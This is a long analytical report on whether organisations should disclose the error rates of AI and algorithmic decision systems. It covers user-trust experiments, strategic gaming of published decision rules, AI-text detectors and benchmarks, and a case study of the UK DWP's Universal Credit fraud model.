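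If the differences are real, whether probabilities or explanations are the better display depends on how accurate the AI is. Assuming that recovering from a wrong prediction means ending up with the right answer, people would do better with probabilities when the AI is right less than about 72% of the time. They would do better with explanations when it is right more often, because there are fewer errors to recover from. When the AI is right 90% of the time, people would be right 72% of the time with probabilities and 77% with explanations.

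People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who used chatbots regularly. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, so she would not need to. Someone who understands "85%" that way could check less because of a figure meant to encourage caution.

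Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 5,151 Americans each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about snake plant care, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots had a confidence label, such as "high confidence" or "30%". On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers labeled with high confidence at 3.77 on average, compared with 3.62 for those labeled with low confidence. The labels were unrelated to whether the answers were right, so the experiment measured how much labels influence people but could not show whether accurate labels would help them.

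People rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others, which suggests that they may already be warier of answers on some subjects. Blanchard and colleagues had found no study that tested this directly. People also bring their own ideas about when a system is likely to be wrong, whether or not its developer describes those conditions.

When users see both a model's overall accuracy and its confidence in each prediction, the accuracy may influence them more. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) reports an exploratory experiment in which a model's stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's willingness to follow it more than its confidence did. That could make it harder for users to decide which answers to check, because the overall accuracy figure is the same for every answer.

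### General warnings

The most familiar disclosure is a line near the chat box saying that AI can make mistakes, which most people already know. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About 70% thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never did.

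Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer when asked about checking the AI's output, 75% said they did so at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never did. Many compared the output with other sources, usually by searching the web. About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, which would catch an absurd error but miss a plausible one, such as an invented birthday. Others did not check because they used AI to save time or had come to trust it after checking at first.

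The survey also asked people to highlight words they liked or disliked in sample messages. They responded better to advice such as "Double-check for accuracy" than to statements that AI makes mistakes. Some wanted to know how to check. Others wanted information that general warnings leave out. One asked "how frequently AI is wrong", and another asked which categories were more reliable.

These preferences are a weak guide to which messages work, because the survey did not test whether any message changed what people did. People also liked statements that AI is constantly improving, which would not help anyone find an error. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI products.

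Experiments suggest that general warnings change little. In one reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, medical students saw either the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes or no warning, and the warning did not change how they took its advice on diagnoses. In another, information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before. However, Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study in which disclaimers about a language model's limitations did reduce excessive trust.

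The effects are probably weak because the same line appears under right and wrong answers. A user who took it seriously would have to check every answer or become slightly more doubtful of them all, as with message A. Links to sources seem to work better because they make checking easier, and Blanchard and colleagues report that such links are associated with less reliance on wrong answers. Explanations can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

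Warning users about errors appears to give organisations only limited protection from legal claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from the chatbot on its website, even though the correct information appeared elsewhere on the site.

### Does admitting uncertainty destroy trust?

Some organisations worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit they could be wrong. The best-known test of this concerns facts and statistics rather than AI. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. They presented facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without indicating how uncertain the facts were.

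People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Numerical ranges had little effect, so an organisation that publishes an error rate with a confidence interval will probably lose less trust than one that adds a vague remark about possible errors.

*Transparent Communication of Evidence Does Not Undermine Public Trust in Evidence* (Kerr et al., 2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that disclosed risks and uncertainties. British participants found the balanced message about COVID-19 vaccines as trustworthy as the persuasive one, and the balanced message about nuclear power more trustworthy.

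In a chatbot experiment by Warren and colleagues, confidence and source labels had only small effects on trust, and trust ratings were often no different from those of people who saw no label. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer made a significant difference. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 5 if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong.

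Stating high confidence may make the damage to trust worse. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence label and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence label. Part of this gap may reflect higher initial trust in the high-confidence group. But the gap fits the interviews, in which people regarded low confidence in a right answer as confusing but acceptable, and high confidence in a wrong answer as a serious failure.

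These results make the fear of a collapse in trust hard to defend, at least for a single answer. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment did become less confident in the AI when it expressed doubt, which a company that wants people to use its product as much as possible might regard as a loss. But the participants benefited, because they answered more questions correctly.

Trust should fall if people trusted a system too much. It is more reasonable to worry that trust could fall too far, as it did with the forecasting model, and that people would then choose something worse. But people in that study were reacting to individual mistakes, which users of any imperfect system will eventually see. Keeping the error rate secret could not prevent this, and users would have no warning before the first mistake.

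### Long use and high stakes

Most of these experiments are short. Participants took about six and a half minutes on average in Warren and colleagues' experiment, and about 24 minutes in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment. Neither experiment can show whether people still pay attention to an error rate or a confidence figure after seeing it every day for a year.

Errors are also much more common in many experiments than in an accurate system. Half of the medical answers in the uncertainty experiment were wrong, so people who checked had a good chance of finding an error. With a system that is wrong 2% of the time, about half of users would get no wrong answers in their first 34. Some people in Kelley and colleagues' survey stopped checking after a long run of good results, and a warning that worked in a laboratory might not have persuaded them to continue.

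In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. In 79% of the cases where something had gone wrong, the user gave no obvious sign of a problem. They also replaced the chatbots' responses, from around 2024, with responses from three newer models. Failures became much less common, but the vast majority were still of the invisible kind.

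The 79% figure suggests that developers who wait for complaints will miss most failures, but it doesn't measure how many errors people believed. A user who says nothing may still have noticed the error and looked elsewhere. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots' answers, points out that conversation records show little of what users privately believe or later decide.

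Long use of AI may also leave people less able to act on information about its errors. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who depend on AI for tasks they could do themselves may lose both the skill and the motivation to do them. They consider this more serious than becoming slower at mental arithmetic because of calculators, which almost never make mistakes. A doctor who has relied on a system for years might know when it tends to be wrong but be less able to make the diagnosis without it. None of the experiments on error information lasted long enough to test this.

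Little is known about how people rely on AI when the stakes are high, either. Yin and colleagues found that a bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction made no difference to how people used the model, but participants could earn at most $4 from it. They caution that doctors making life-or-death decisions might behave differently. It is hard to guess how, because doctors have stronger reasons to check the model's predictions and more knowledge to check them with, but often less time.

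## Does information about errors help people game the system?

The experiments on reliance involved users, who want a system's output to be right. Decision subjects often want it to be favourable, and some would use information about the system to get a result they do not deserve. Organisations often give this as their reason for secrecy, as the British government has done in withholding details of its model for detecting benefit fraud. Revealing the rule by which a system judges people does create this risk, but revealing only how often the system is wrong creates a much smaller one.

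### The case for secrecy

A bank cannot observe whether an applicant will repay a loan, so its software relies on proxies, facts that tend to accompany repayment, such as a long credit history. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) defines gaming as deliberately changing a proxy without changing the quality it stands for. If an algorithm judges people's health from their fitness trackers, strapping the tracker to a dog is gaming, but taking up running is not.

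Honest people can suffer from other people's gaming. Bambauer and Zarsky describe guidelines that told American police which drivers to suspect of carrying drugs. The signs included a single key on the keyring, bags from fast food restaurants and an air freshener. Suppose these signs lead police to stop 80 couriers and 120 innocent drivers. If drug rings learn the list and 60 of the couriers remove the signs from their cars, police will stop 20 couriers and the same 120 innocent drivers. The share of stopped drivers who are carrying drugs falls from 40% to 14%.

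Gaming takes knowledge, money and a willingness to mislead, so it tends to favour people who are wealthy, well educated or unscrupulous. Bambauer and Zarsky warn that, in the worst case, a system's results reflect little except people's willingness to game it. An organisation can therefore argue that secrecy protects honest applicants as well as itself. Bambauer and Zarsky do not conclude that every rule should be secret, and they also discuss changing the rule often, adding randomness and relying on facts that are hard to change, all of which they say have drawbacks.

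In The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026), Eli Talbert, a data scientist who works for the US military, recommends explaining how a system works to regulators but not to the people it is used to judge. He writes that once people understood the logic of credit scores, an industry grew up to raise the scores without making anyone more likely to repay, and that websites responded to search rankings in a similar way. He thinks disclosing a system's criteria is risky when people have strong incentives to beat the system, can work out how their data affect the result, and are judged by a measure that differs from what the organisation cares about. Under those conditions, he argues, people can adapt faster than the organisation can revise its rule.

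### What each kind of information reveals

Both arguments are mainly about disclosing the decision rule. An organisation could instead disclose only the inputs, the error conditions or the error rates, and each would help a cheat in a different way. The table applies this to an imaginary fraud detector.

| Information | Example | What a dishonest claimant could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | The points for each fact about a claim, and the total that triggers a flag | Calculate the cheapest change that avoids a flag |
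| Inputs | The software uses income, address and household size | Guess which facts to change, but not by how much |
| Error conditions | The software often misses undeclared cash wages | Choose a type of fraud that the software misses |
| Error rates | The software flags 95% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones | Judge whether fraud is worth the risk |

Information about a fraud detector's errors helps cheats more in some cases than in others. If dishonest claimants know where the detector misses fraud, they can use that to avoid being caught. Information about where it wrongly flags honest people mainly helps those people challenge a flag, though it may also help some cheats. For example, if the detector often flags honest claimants with irregular incomes, a dishonest claimant might try to make their income look steady.

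### Raising the cutoff

Computer scientists study the disclosure of decision rules under the name "strategic classification", after *Strategic Classification* (2015), a paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. They model the problem as a game between a "Jury", such as a bank, and a "Contestant", who stands for the people it judges. The Jury publishes its rule first. A person with data *x* then presents whatever data *u* give the largest value of

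benefit of the decision on *u* − cost of changing *x* to *u*.

The Jury tries to choose the rule that will make the fewest mistakes after everyone has responded in this way.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and only those with a credit score of 600 or more before any inflation will repay it. Applicants can inflate their scores for $10 a point, using tricks such as holding extra credit cards, which do not affect their ability to repay. Each would pay up to $500 to get the loan, so each would add up to 50 points. The table compares two published cutoffs, assuming that scores are spread evenly within each row.

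| Honest score | Applicants | Will repay? | Cutoff 600 | Cutoff 650 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 550 | 200 | No | Rejected | Rejected |
| 550–599 | 150 | No | Approved after inflating their scores | Rejected |
| 600–649 | 250 | Yes | Approved | Approved after inflating their scores |
| 650 or more | 400 | Yes | Approved | Approved |

With a cutoff of 600, the bank wrongly approves 150 people. Raising the cutoff to 650 eliminates these errors, because nobody with an honest score below 600 can afford to reach it. But 250 creditworthy applicants have to inflate their scores, at an average cost of $255 each. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the average cost to qualified people the "social burden" and proves that it never falls as the cutoff rises. In this example, it rises from $0 to $98 per creditworthy applicant.

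The higher cutoff is even worse for people who refuse to misrepresent themselves. If half of the applicants in every row refuse, the bank wrongly approves 75 people with a cutoff of 600, and wrongly rejects 125 creditworthy people with a cutoff of 650, all of whom told the truth. A bank that assumes everyone cheats can therefore make more mistakes than one that ignores cheating.

Real systems are also harder to adjust than this one. Hardt and colleagues proved that the best rule is a simple cutoff when the costs of changing data have a special mathematical form, as *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) explains. But finding the best rule is computationally intractable in general, according to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026).

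### Hiding the rule

The bank could keep its cutoff secret, but applicants would then try to guess it. Hardt and colleagues warned that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, mention a German campaign that collected people's credit data to reverse-engineer the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

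Ghalme and colleagues asked what happens when people respond to an imperfect guess. They define the "price of opacity" as

error rate when people respond to their guess − error rate when they respond to the true rule.

If the price is positive, the organisation would make fewer mistakes by publishing its rule. The next table gives the price for the imaginary bank, again assuming that all applicants are willing to inflate their scores.

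| True cutoff | Cutoff applicants expect | Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Price of opacity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 650 (published) | 0 | – |
| 650 | 640 | 250 | 25 |
| 650 | 660 | 50 | 5 |
| 600 | 600 (published) | 150 | – |
| 600 | 590 | 0 | −15 |
| 600 | 610 | 120 | −3 |

In the second row, applicants guess that the cutoff is 640, which is only ten points too low. Everyone with an honest score from 600 to 639 inflates it to exactly 640, and the 50 people with honest scores from 640 to 649 don't inflate theirs because they think they already qualify. The bank rejects all 250, although every one of them would have repaid. It had raised its cutoff to 650 because it expected these people to inflate their scores to that level, but they didn't know how far to go because the cutoff was secret.

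The price is negative in the last two rows because the bank had not adjusted its cutoff for gaming. With a cutoff of 600, every applicant who successfully games the rule is wrongly approved, so confusing applicants improves the bank's decisions. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases with a negative price. Secrecy can therefore help an organisation that has not adjusted its rule for gaming and harm one that has.

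They also prove a condition under which secrecy must reduce accuracy. It concerns the people whose result depends on whether they respond to the true rule or to their guess. Each of them gets the wrong decision either when the rule is public or when it is secret, but not both. If this group is more than twice as large as the total number of errors under the public rule, fewer than half of its members get the wrong decision when the rule is public, so more than half must get it when the rule is secret. In the second row, the group is 25% of applicants and the published rule produces no errors, so the condition holds.

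Ghalme and colleagues estimated how much hiding the rule increases error, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American website where people lend to each other. They trained Hardt's algorithm on six features that applicants could change, including the size of the loan and how much of their card limit they had used. Then they simulated applicants who knew the rule and others who had to infer it from examples of earlier decisions. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples, and still by about 4 points when each had 4,096.

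Creditworthy applicants bore much of the harm. In the simulation, when applicants had few examples to learn from, roughly half of the creditworthy ones were rejected but would have succeeded had they known the rule. One simulated borrower would have been approved on her true data. Nearly all her contacts on the site had been refused loans, so she misjudged the rule, changed her data and was refused too. People with more contacts had more examples to learn from, so keeping the rule secret favoured them.

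These results come from simulated gaming, and the "right" answers were Prosper's own risk ratings rather than records of who repaid. The results also depend on the lender not being able to predict what applicants will guess. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender who could predict this could learn an accurate rule to use in secret, but few lenders are likely to know their applicants' mistaken beliefs that well.

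### When publishing the rule changes what people do

Applicants to the imaginary bank wasted their money, because inflating a score does not help anyone repay a loan. Sometimes a published rule encourages useful effort instead. In *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) analyse an employer who cannot see which applicants are talented. The employer's software uses one feature that makes people more productive, such as education, and another that is only correlated with talent and is very easy to fake. Suppose this second feature is the web browser an applicant uses.

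If the rule is secret, applicants know that education counts but not that the browser does. Talented people already stand out by their browsers, so they have less reason to study. Once the employer publishes the rule, everyone switches to the favoured browser, and browser choice no longer predicts talent. Talented people then have to study more to stand out. If studying is much easier for them than for others, only they do it, and the employer can identify them. If it is only slightly easier, everybody studies more and the employer cannot tell the two groups apart. The employer may still gain, because the people it hires are more productive.

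The employer may gain more from publishing its rule when the fakeable feature is a good predictor, because that is when talented people neglect their studies most. But the applicants have to do the extra studying. Wang and colleagues find that in most cases where the employer prefers a public rule, the applicants prefer a secret one, and vice versa. Both can benefit when studying takes moderate effort. The paper is purely theoretical, and its conclusion depends on the effort being productive, so it is no reason for a lender to publish a rule that rewards people for holding extra credit cards.

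### How often is gaming possible?

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that gaming is possible in far fewer cases than organisations claim. The decision must rely on a proxy that is only loosely tied to the quality that matters, and people must be able to change that proxy for less than a favourable decision is worth to them. They must also still lack the quality after making the change. Someone who learns that lenders value prompt payment and starts paying debts on time isn't gaming the system, because they have become a better borrower.

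Much of the information about a system fails these tests. Cofone and Strandburg imagine parole software that predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested again, as a stand-in for whether they will commit a violent crime. Publishing that choice would let lawyers argue that arrests are a poor measure of violence, but it would not help prisoners lower their scores. Similarly, a short applicant for a job stacking shelves who learns that the software prefers tall people cannot change their height, but they can point out that short people are better at stacking the lower shelves.

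Even a list of the inputs people can change may not help them much if they don't know how each is weighted. Machine learning systems combine many inputs in complicated ways, so a cheat might have to change several at once and could easily get a worse result. This argument is weaker if people can test the system repeatedly, because they can then find a combination that works without understanding why. Bambauer and Zarsky note that keeping a rule secret sometimes requires preventing such tests.

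Cofone and Strandburg add that organisations have their own reasons for secrecy, such as hiding a badly designed system. An employer with plenty of good applicants loses little by rejecting some of them unfairly, and a benefits office bears only part of the harm when it wrongly flags someone. If outsiders cannot see the errors, neither has much reason to reduce them.

In 2026 the two scholars extended this argument to error profiles. They propose that organisations publish these profiles, and that any organisation with large unexplained differences in its error rates be required to justify its system or disclose more. Regulators or independent auditors, rather than the public, could see any details that would help people cheat. An organisation that could not produce an error profile for an important system would fail a basic test.

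They also use the profile to judge whether a fear of gaming is plausible. People who game a lender's software get approvals they do not deserve. If the software already makes many undeserved approvals, the lender evidently does not mind them much, and its sudden concern about gaming deserves suspicion. The concern is more believable if such approvals are rare. They argue that very accurate systems are seldom easy to game, because their proxies are usually tied closely to the quality that matters, and that very inaccurate systems have little accuracy to protect, so the difficult cases lie in between.

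High accuracy is weaker evidence of safety than this suggests, because organisations often measure it while the rule is still secret. The imaginary bank's cutoff of 600 produced no mistakes when applicants reported their scores honestly, but 150 mistakes once they knew the cutoff. Cofone and Strandburg accept that such cases exist. Their example is being seen at a gang's hideout, which is a very reliable sign of membership until the gang learns that the police are watching and moves. They consider these cases rare, but an organisation can find out whether it has one only by asking how hard its inputs would be to fake.

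### Can an error rate encourage cheating?

Cofone and Strandburg claim that error profiles raise no legitimate concern about gaming. They are nearly right about false positive rates. Knowing that the software flags 5% of honest claims helps an honest claimant better judge what a flag means, but it doesn't show a dishonest claimant how to avoid being flagged.

False negative rates are different, because they show how likely a cheat is to get away with it. Suppose that a false claim brings in $500 if nobody detects it, and leads to a penalty of $5,000 and no payment if somebody does. If *d* is the probability of detection, the average gain from cheating is

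(1 − *d*) × 500 − *d* × 5,000.

This is positive when *d* is below 500/5,500, or 9.1%. In general, cheating pays when the probability of detection is below

gain / (gain + penalty).

Claimants who believe that the office detects 20% of false claims expect to lose $600 on average by making one. If the office then reveals that it detects only 5%, they can expect to gain $225. This could persuade more people to make false claims, although it would not help them fool the software, which is what gaming usually means. Publishing rates for separate groups could have the same effect. If the overall rate is 20% but the rate for self-employed people is 5%, self-employed people would learn that their false claims are unlikely to be detected.

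Publishing a high detection rate would deter fraud. The benefits software in the earlier example flags 95% of fraudulent claims, so if caseworkers follow up its flags properly, the office should want everyone to know that. Only an office with a low detection rate has a reason to hide it, and doing so also keeps the taxpayers who fund the office from seeing how poorly it performs.

Withholding only the false negative rate may not keep it secret, because Chouldechova's identity links it to the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right and the base rate. Someone who knew that the software flagged 5% of honest claims, that 16% of its flags were right and that 1% of claims were fraudulent could work out that it caught about 95% of fraud. In practice, an office often does not know the base rate or the false negative rate, because nobody records the fraud that the software misses.

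The calculation also assumes that people weigh the odds, and evidence from tax collection suggests that many do not. In *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2023), Bergolo and colleagues worked with Uruguay's tax authority to send letters to about 20,000 small and medium-sized firms. Some letters gave truthful figures, varied at random, for the probability of an audit and the size of the penalties. Firms that received this information paid about 6% more tax. If they were calculating whether evasion was worthwhile, those given a higher probability of an audit should have paid more than those given a lower one, but they did not pay noticeably more.

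Bergolo and colleagues conclude that the letters worked by frightening firms. This finding makes it less likely that publishing a modest detection rate would cause a wave of fraud. It is weaker evidence about a very low rate published in a technical report, because a letter from the tax authority is alarming in itself. Organised criminals may also calculate more carefully than small firms do.

### Detectors of AI-written text

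A teacher who uses an AI-text detector needs its false positive rate to judge how likely a flag is to be right. Suppose students hand in 200 essays, 20 of them written by AI, and the detector catches 18 of these. At the 1% false positive rate Turnitin reported, it would also flag about two honest essays, so about 90% of its flags would be right. If everyone in the class were writing in a second language, and the rate for such writers were 10%, it would flag 18 honest essays and only half of its flags would be right. A teacher who knew only the 1% figure could trust a false flag and ruin an honest student's record.

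None of these false positive figures would help a student cheat. A guilty student could cite them in defence, but that defence would be reasonable if half of all flags were wrong. A list of the conditions in which the detector misses AI text would be more useful to cheats. For example, students who learned that the detector rarely recognised text reworded by a second program could use such a program to avoid being flagged.

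Keeping that list secret does little to prevent cheating if students can use the detector themselves, because they can submit an essay, reword the suspicious passages and repeat until it passes. A school that wants to prevent this has to restrict access to the detector, which also stops honest students from checking whether it would wrongly flag their essays. Teachers can avoid the problem by relying less on the detector, for example by asking students to explain their essays in person.

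### Private test questions

Publishers of AI benchmarks can disclose error rates without making their tests easy to game. In this setting, a model's developer is like a decision subject, and the people choosing a model are the users. Artificial Analysis publishes the scores, subjects and scoring formula of its AA-Omniscience test but keeps most of the questions private. A developer who knows the formula can lower a model's hallucination rate by training it to abstain when it lacks an answer, which is what the testers want. If the developer also knew the questions, it could train the model to recite the answers.

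When test questions are private, outsiders cannot check the answer key for mistakes, so they have to trust the testers. The questions may not stay private, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers. Even a developer who never sees the questions can get a lucky high score by submitting many versions of a model and publicising only the best result. Testers can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or publishing every result.

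### Reducing gaming without hiding errors

Random checks deter cheating even when everybody knows about them, because nobody can predict which claims will be checked. If the benefits software catches only 5% of fraud, checking 4.3% of the unflagged claims at random would raise the chance of detecting a false claim to 9.1%, the point at which making one stops being worthwhile. This assumes that a check always uncovers fraud. An office with 10,000 claims would need about 430 checks.

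Those checks would uncover only about four fraudulent claims, so almost everyone checked would be honest. The checks would mainly deter fraud, but they would also help estimate how much the software misses. Finding four in 430 would suggest that about 0.9% of unflagged claims were fraudulent, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4% to 2.4%. The law sometimes limits random checks. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that the US Constitution prevents police from stopping people at random to confuse criminals about what officers are looking for.

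Organisations can also choose inputs that are easy to produce for people who have the desired quality but hard to fake for those who don't. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of an employer looking for a hardworking supervisor. Asking employees whether they would work hard is useless, since anyone can say yes. Watching how hard they work for a few weeks is better, and looking at their performance over several years is better still.

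If inflating a credit score cost $50 a point instead of $10, the imaginary bank's applicants could add only ten points. A cutoff of 610 would then prevent every wrong approval, and the total cost to creditworthy applicants would fall from $63,750 to $13,750. But using inputs that people can't change may be unfair. An algorithm that relies on postcodes is hard to game, but it judges people by where they live, which they may not be able to afford to change.

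An organisation can use either remedy without hiding its errors, and can further reduce the risk of gaming by giving different people different information. The arrangement below is based on Cofone and Strandburg's proposals and on what users need.

| Audience | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | What the system predicts, where its data come from, and its error rates overall and by group |
| Decision subjects | The data held about them, the kinds of information the system uses and how to challenge a decision |
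| Users | The share of flags that are right, and the conditions in which errors are common |
| Regulators and auditors | The full decision rule, the test results and the types of case the system misses |

Talbert would be stricter about the first row and have organisations report significant differences between groups to regulators but not to the public. He gives no example of anyone using such figures to game a system, and his arguments concern decision criteria, which these figures do not reveal. However, the deterrence calculation is a reason for caution when the detection rate is very low for some group. An office in that position could show the figure to its regulator at once and publish it after introducing random checks.

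Disclosure to regulators works only if they can understand what they receive and are willing to act on it. Talbert therefore calls for independent auditors with the power to inspect systems, and suggests giving qualified researchers access in secure facilities like those the US Census Bureau runs for confidential data. Auditors may have their own reasons to overlook problems, especially if the company they inspect pays them.

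Information given to users is the hardest to keep secret, because a benefits system may have thousands of caseworkers and a list of its blind spots could easily leak. The office does not have to give caseworkers that list. It can tell them when a flag is likely to be wrong, which they need to know to treat claimants fairly, and have a small specialist team look for the kinds of fraud the software misses.

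## What happened when a government withheld its fraud model's errors?

The United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people on low incomes. New claimants usually wait about five weeks for their first payment, so many ask for an advance, which they later repay. DWP at first refused to publish any results for its fraud algorithms because fraudsters might use them, but it has since released some.

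DWP introduced the model in 2021. As Trendall (2026) recounts in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the National Audit Office had found about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims for advances in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and refers the riskiest requests to an employee, who decides whether to pay. DWP mixes these referrals with some low-risk requests and doesn't tell employees which are which, so they are less likely to refuse a request just because software flagged it. This also means they have little use for the share of flags that are right. Managers, ministers and members of Parliament (MPs) need that figure because they decide whether to keep the model.

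### From refusal to partial disclosure

An MP asked DWP about the trials of its algorithms. In its answer, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, DWP said it had no plans to publish how the algorithms worked or what the trials had found, because the material "contains information that fraudulent actors could use". DWP gave this reason for withholding both, although the trial results would be much less useful to a fraudster than details of how the algorithms worked.

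DWP later gave an 11-page fairness analysis from February 2024 to the Public Law Project, a legal charity that had requested it under freedom of information law. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the analysis found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in how often the model referred people and in how those referrals turned out. But DWP had blacked out which age groups the model flagged more often, how it treated different nationalities, and whether disabled people did better or worse than others. Officials said this was to stop people from gaming the system.

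In July 2025, DWP published a newer analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, which named the groups and covered requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares the groups by how likely the model was to flag them and how likely those flags were to be correct. It counts a flag as correct if the employee refused the advance.

| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of a flag | Relative likelihood that a flag is correct |
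|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model flagged people aged 66 and over at 49 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but the older group made up only 0.1% of the data. Few people of that age can claim Universal Credit.

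To see what the ratios mean for honest claimants, suppose the model flags 10 of every 1,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and 3 of those flags are correct. It would then flag 28 of every 1,000 requests from people aged 55 to 65, and about 5 of those flags would be correct. The older group would have about 23 false flags per 1,000 requests, compared with 7 for the younger group. The true numbers are unknown, but false flags must have been at least 2.8 times as common in the older group, because it had 2.8 times as many flags and a larger share of them were wrong.

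Flags for non-UK nationals were about as reliable as those for UK nationals, and the small difference could be due to chance. But false flags were about 2.3 times as common among requests from non-UK nationals. Chouldechova's identity allows both to be true.

DWP regards a pair of ratios as a good sign if both are above 1 or both are below 1. The results for people over 44 and for non-UK nationals were inconsistent by this test. DWP wrote that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for the older age groups, and committed to retraining it. It kept using the model in the meantime, concluding that there was little risk of unfair treatment. It argued that an employee makes every decision and that honest people flagged by the model typically got their advance only one day later than others.

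The test is poor. Couples passed it because both their ratios were below 1, yet their flags were only about a quarter as likely to be correct as single claimants' flags. If more than about 21% of single claimants' flags were correct, couples had more false flags per request than single claimants, even though the model flagged couples less often.

The assessment did not cover race, sex or disability, because fewer than 70% of the people the model flagged had answered DWP's optional equality questions. Trendall quotes Amnesty International's warning to MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". An employee's refusal also does not prove fraud, and if an employee wrongly refuses an honest person, the error counts as a success for the model.

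### "Around 3 times more effective"

All the figures in the table are ratios. A ratio of 2.80 could mean 28 flags against 10 in every 1,000 requests, or 280 against 100. DWP's main figure for the model's overall performance is also a ratio. It describes the model as "around 3 times more effective" at identifying fraud risk than a random control sample, and a statistical annex puts the figure at 2.9. It comes from dividing the share of flagged requests that employees confirm as fraudulent by the share they confirm in the control sample. Therefore

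share of flags that are correct = 2.9 × fraud rate in the control sample.

The assessment gives neither of these rates. If 1% of the control sample was fraudulent, about 3% of the model's flags were correct, and if 20% was fraudulent, 58% were correct. The assessment's description of the model is consistent with both figures.

It is also unclear what DWP compared the flags with. The annex explains that the control sample combines random high-risk and low-risk requests in equal proportions. Suppose that employees confirm fraud in a share *v* of high-risk requests and a share *m* of low-risk ones. The fraud rate in the whole sample is then (*v* + *m*)/2, and the ratio is

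*v* / ((*v* + *m*)/2) = 2*v* / (*v* + *m*).

This cannot be more than 2, even if none of the low-risk requests is fraudulent, so DWP must have calculated its 2.9 another way. It may have weighted the two halves to match their shares of all requests, or used only the low-risk half.

If DWP did weight the halves, the ratio is less impressive. When flagged requests are 2.9 times as likely as the average request to be fraudulent, the model catches 2.9% of fraud for every 1% of requests it flags. Random selection would catch 1%, so a ratio of 3 is a modest achievement for a model that flags few requests. A DWP spokesperson told Trendall's colleagues that the model was "three times better at identifying fraud risk", and someone who heard that could easily imagine that it caught most fraud.

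### Seventeen blank fields and 7,000 rejections

In December 2025, DWP added the model to a government register of algorithms in the public sector. In the entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP withheld 17 fields under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects information that could help criminals. These fields include the model's name, version and architecture, most details of its training data, and how often DWP uses it. DWP did not withhold the performance field, but gave only the "around 3 times" figure and the length of payment delays. The entry contains no error rate, and DWP did not claim in it that publishing one would help fraudsters.

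The next day, DWP's most senior official wrote to MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5.0 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that employees then rejected (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). The MPs' committee published the letter in January 2026.

These 7,000 rejections are the model's correct flags, as DWP defines them. Dividing them by the total number of flags over the same three years would give the share that were correct, but the scale of the model's use is one of the 17 withheld fields. The table shows how much this share depends on the missing total. It assumes that the model scores 1.4 million requests a year (the number of advances DWP paid in 2024–25), that the rejections were spread evenly over the three years, and that the 2.9 compares flags with all requests.

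| Requests that are fraudulent | Flags that are correct | False flags per year | False positive rate | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 78,000 | 5.6% | 17% |
| 5% | 15% | 14,000 | 1.0% | 3% |
| 20% | 58% | 1,700 | 0.15% | 0.8% |

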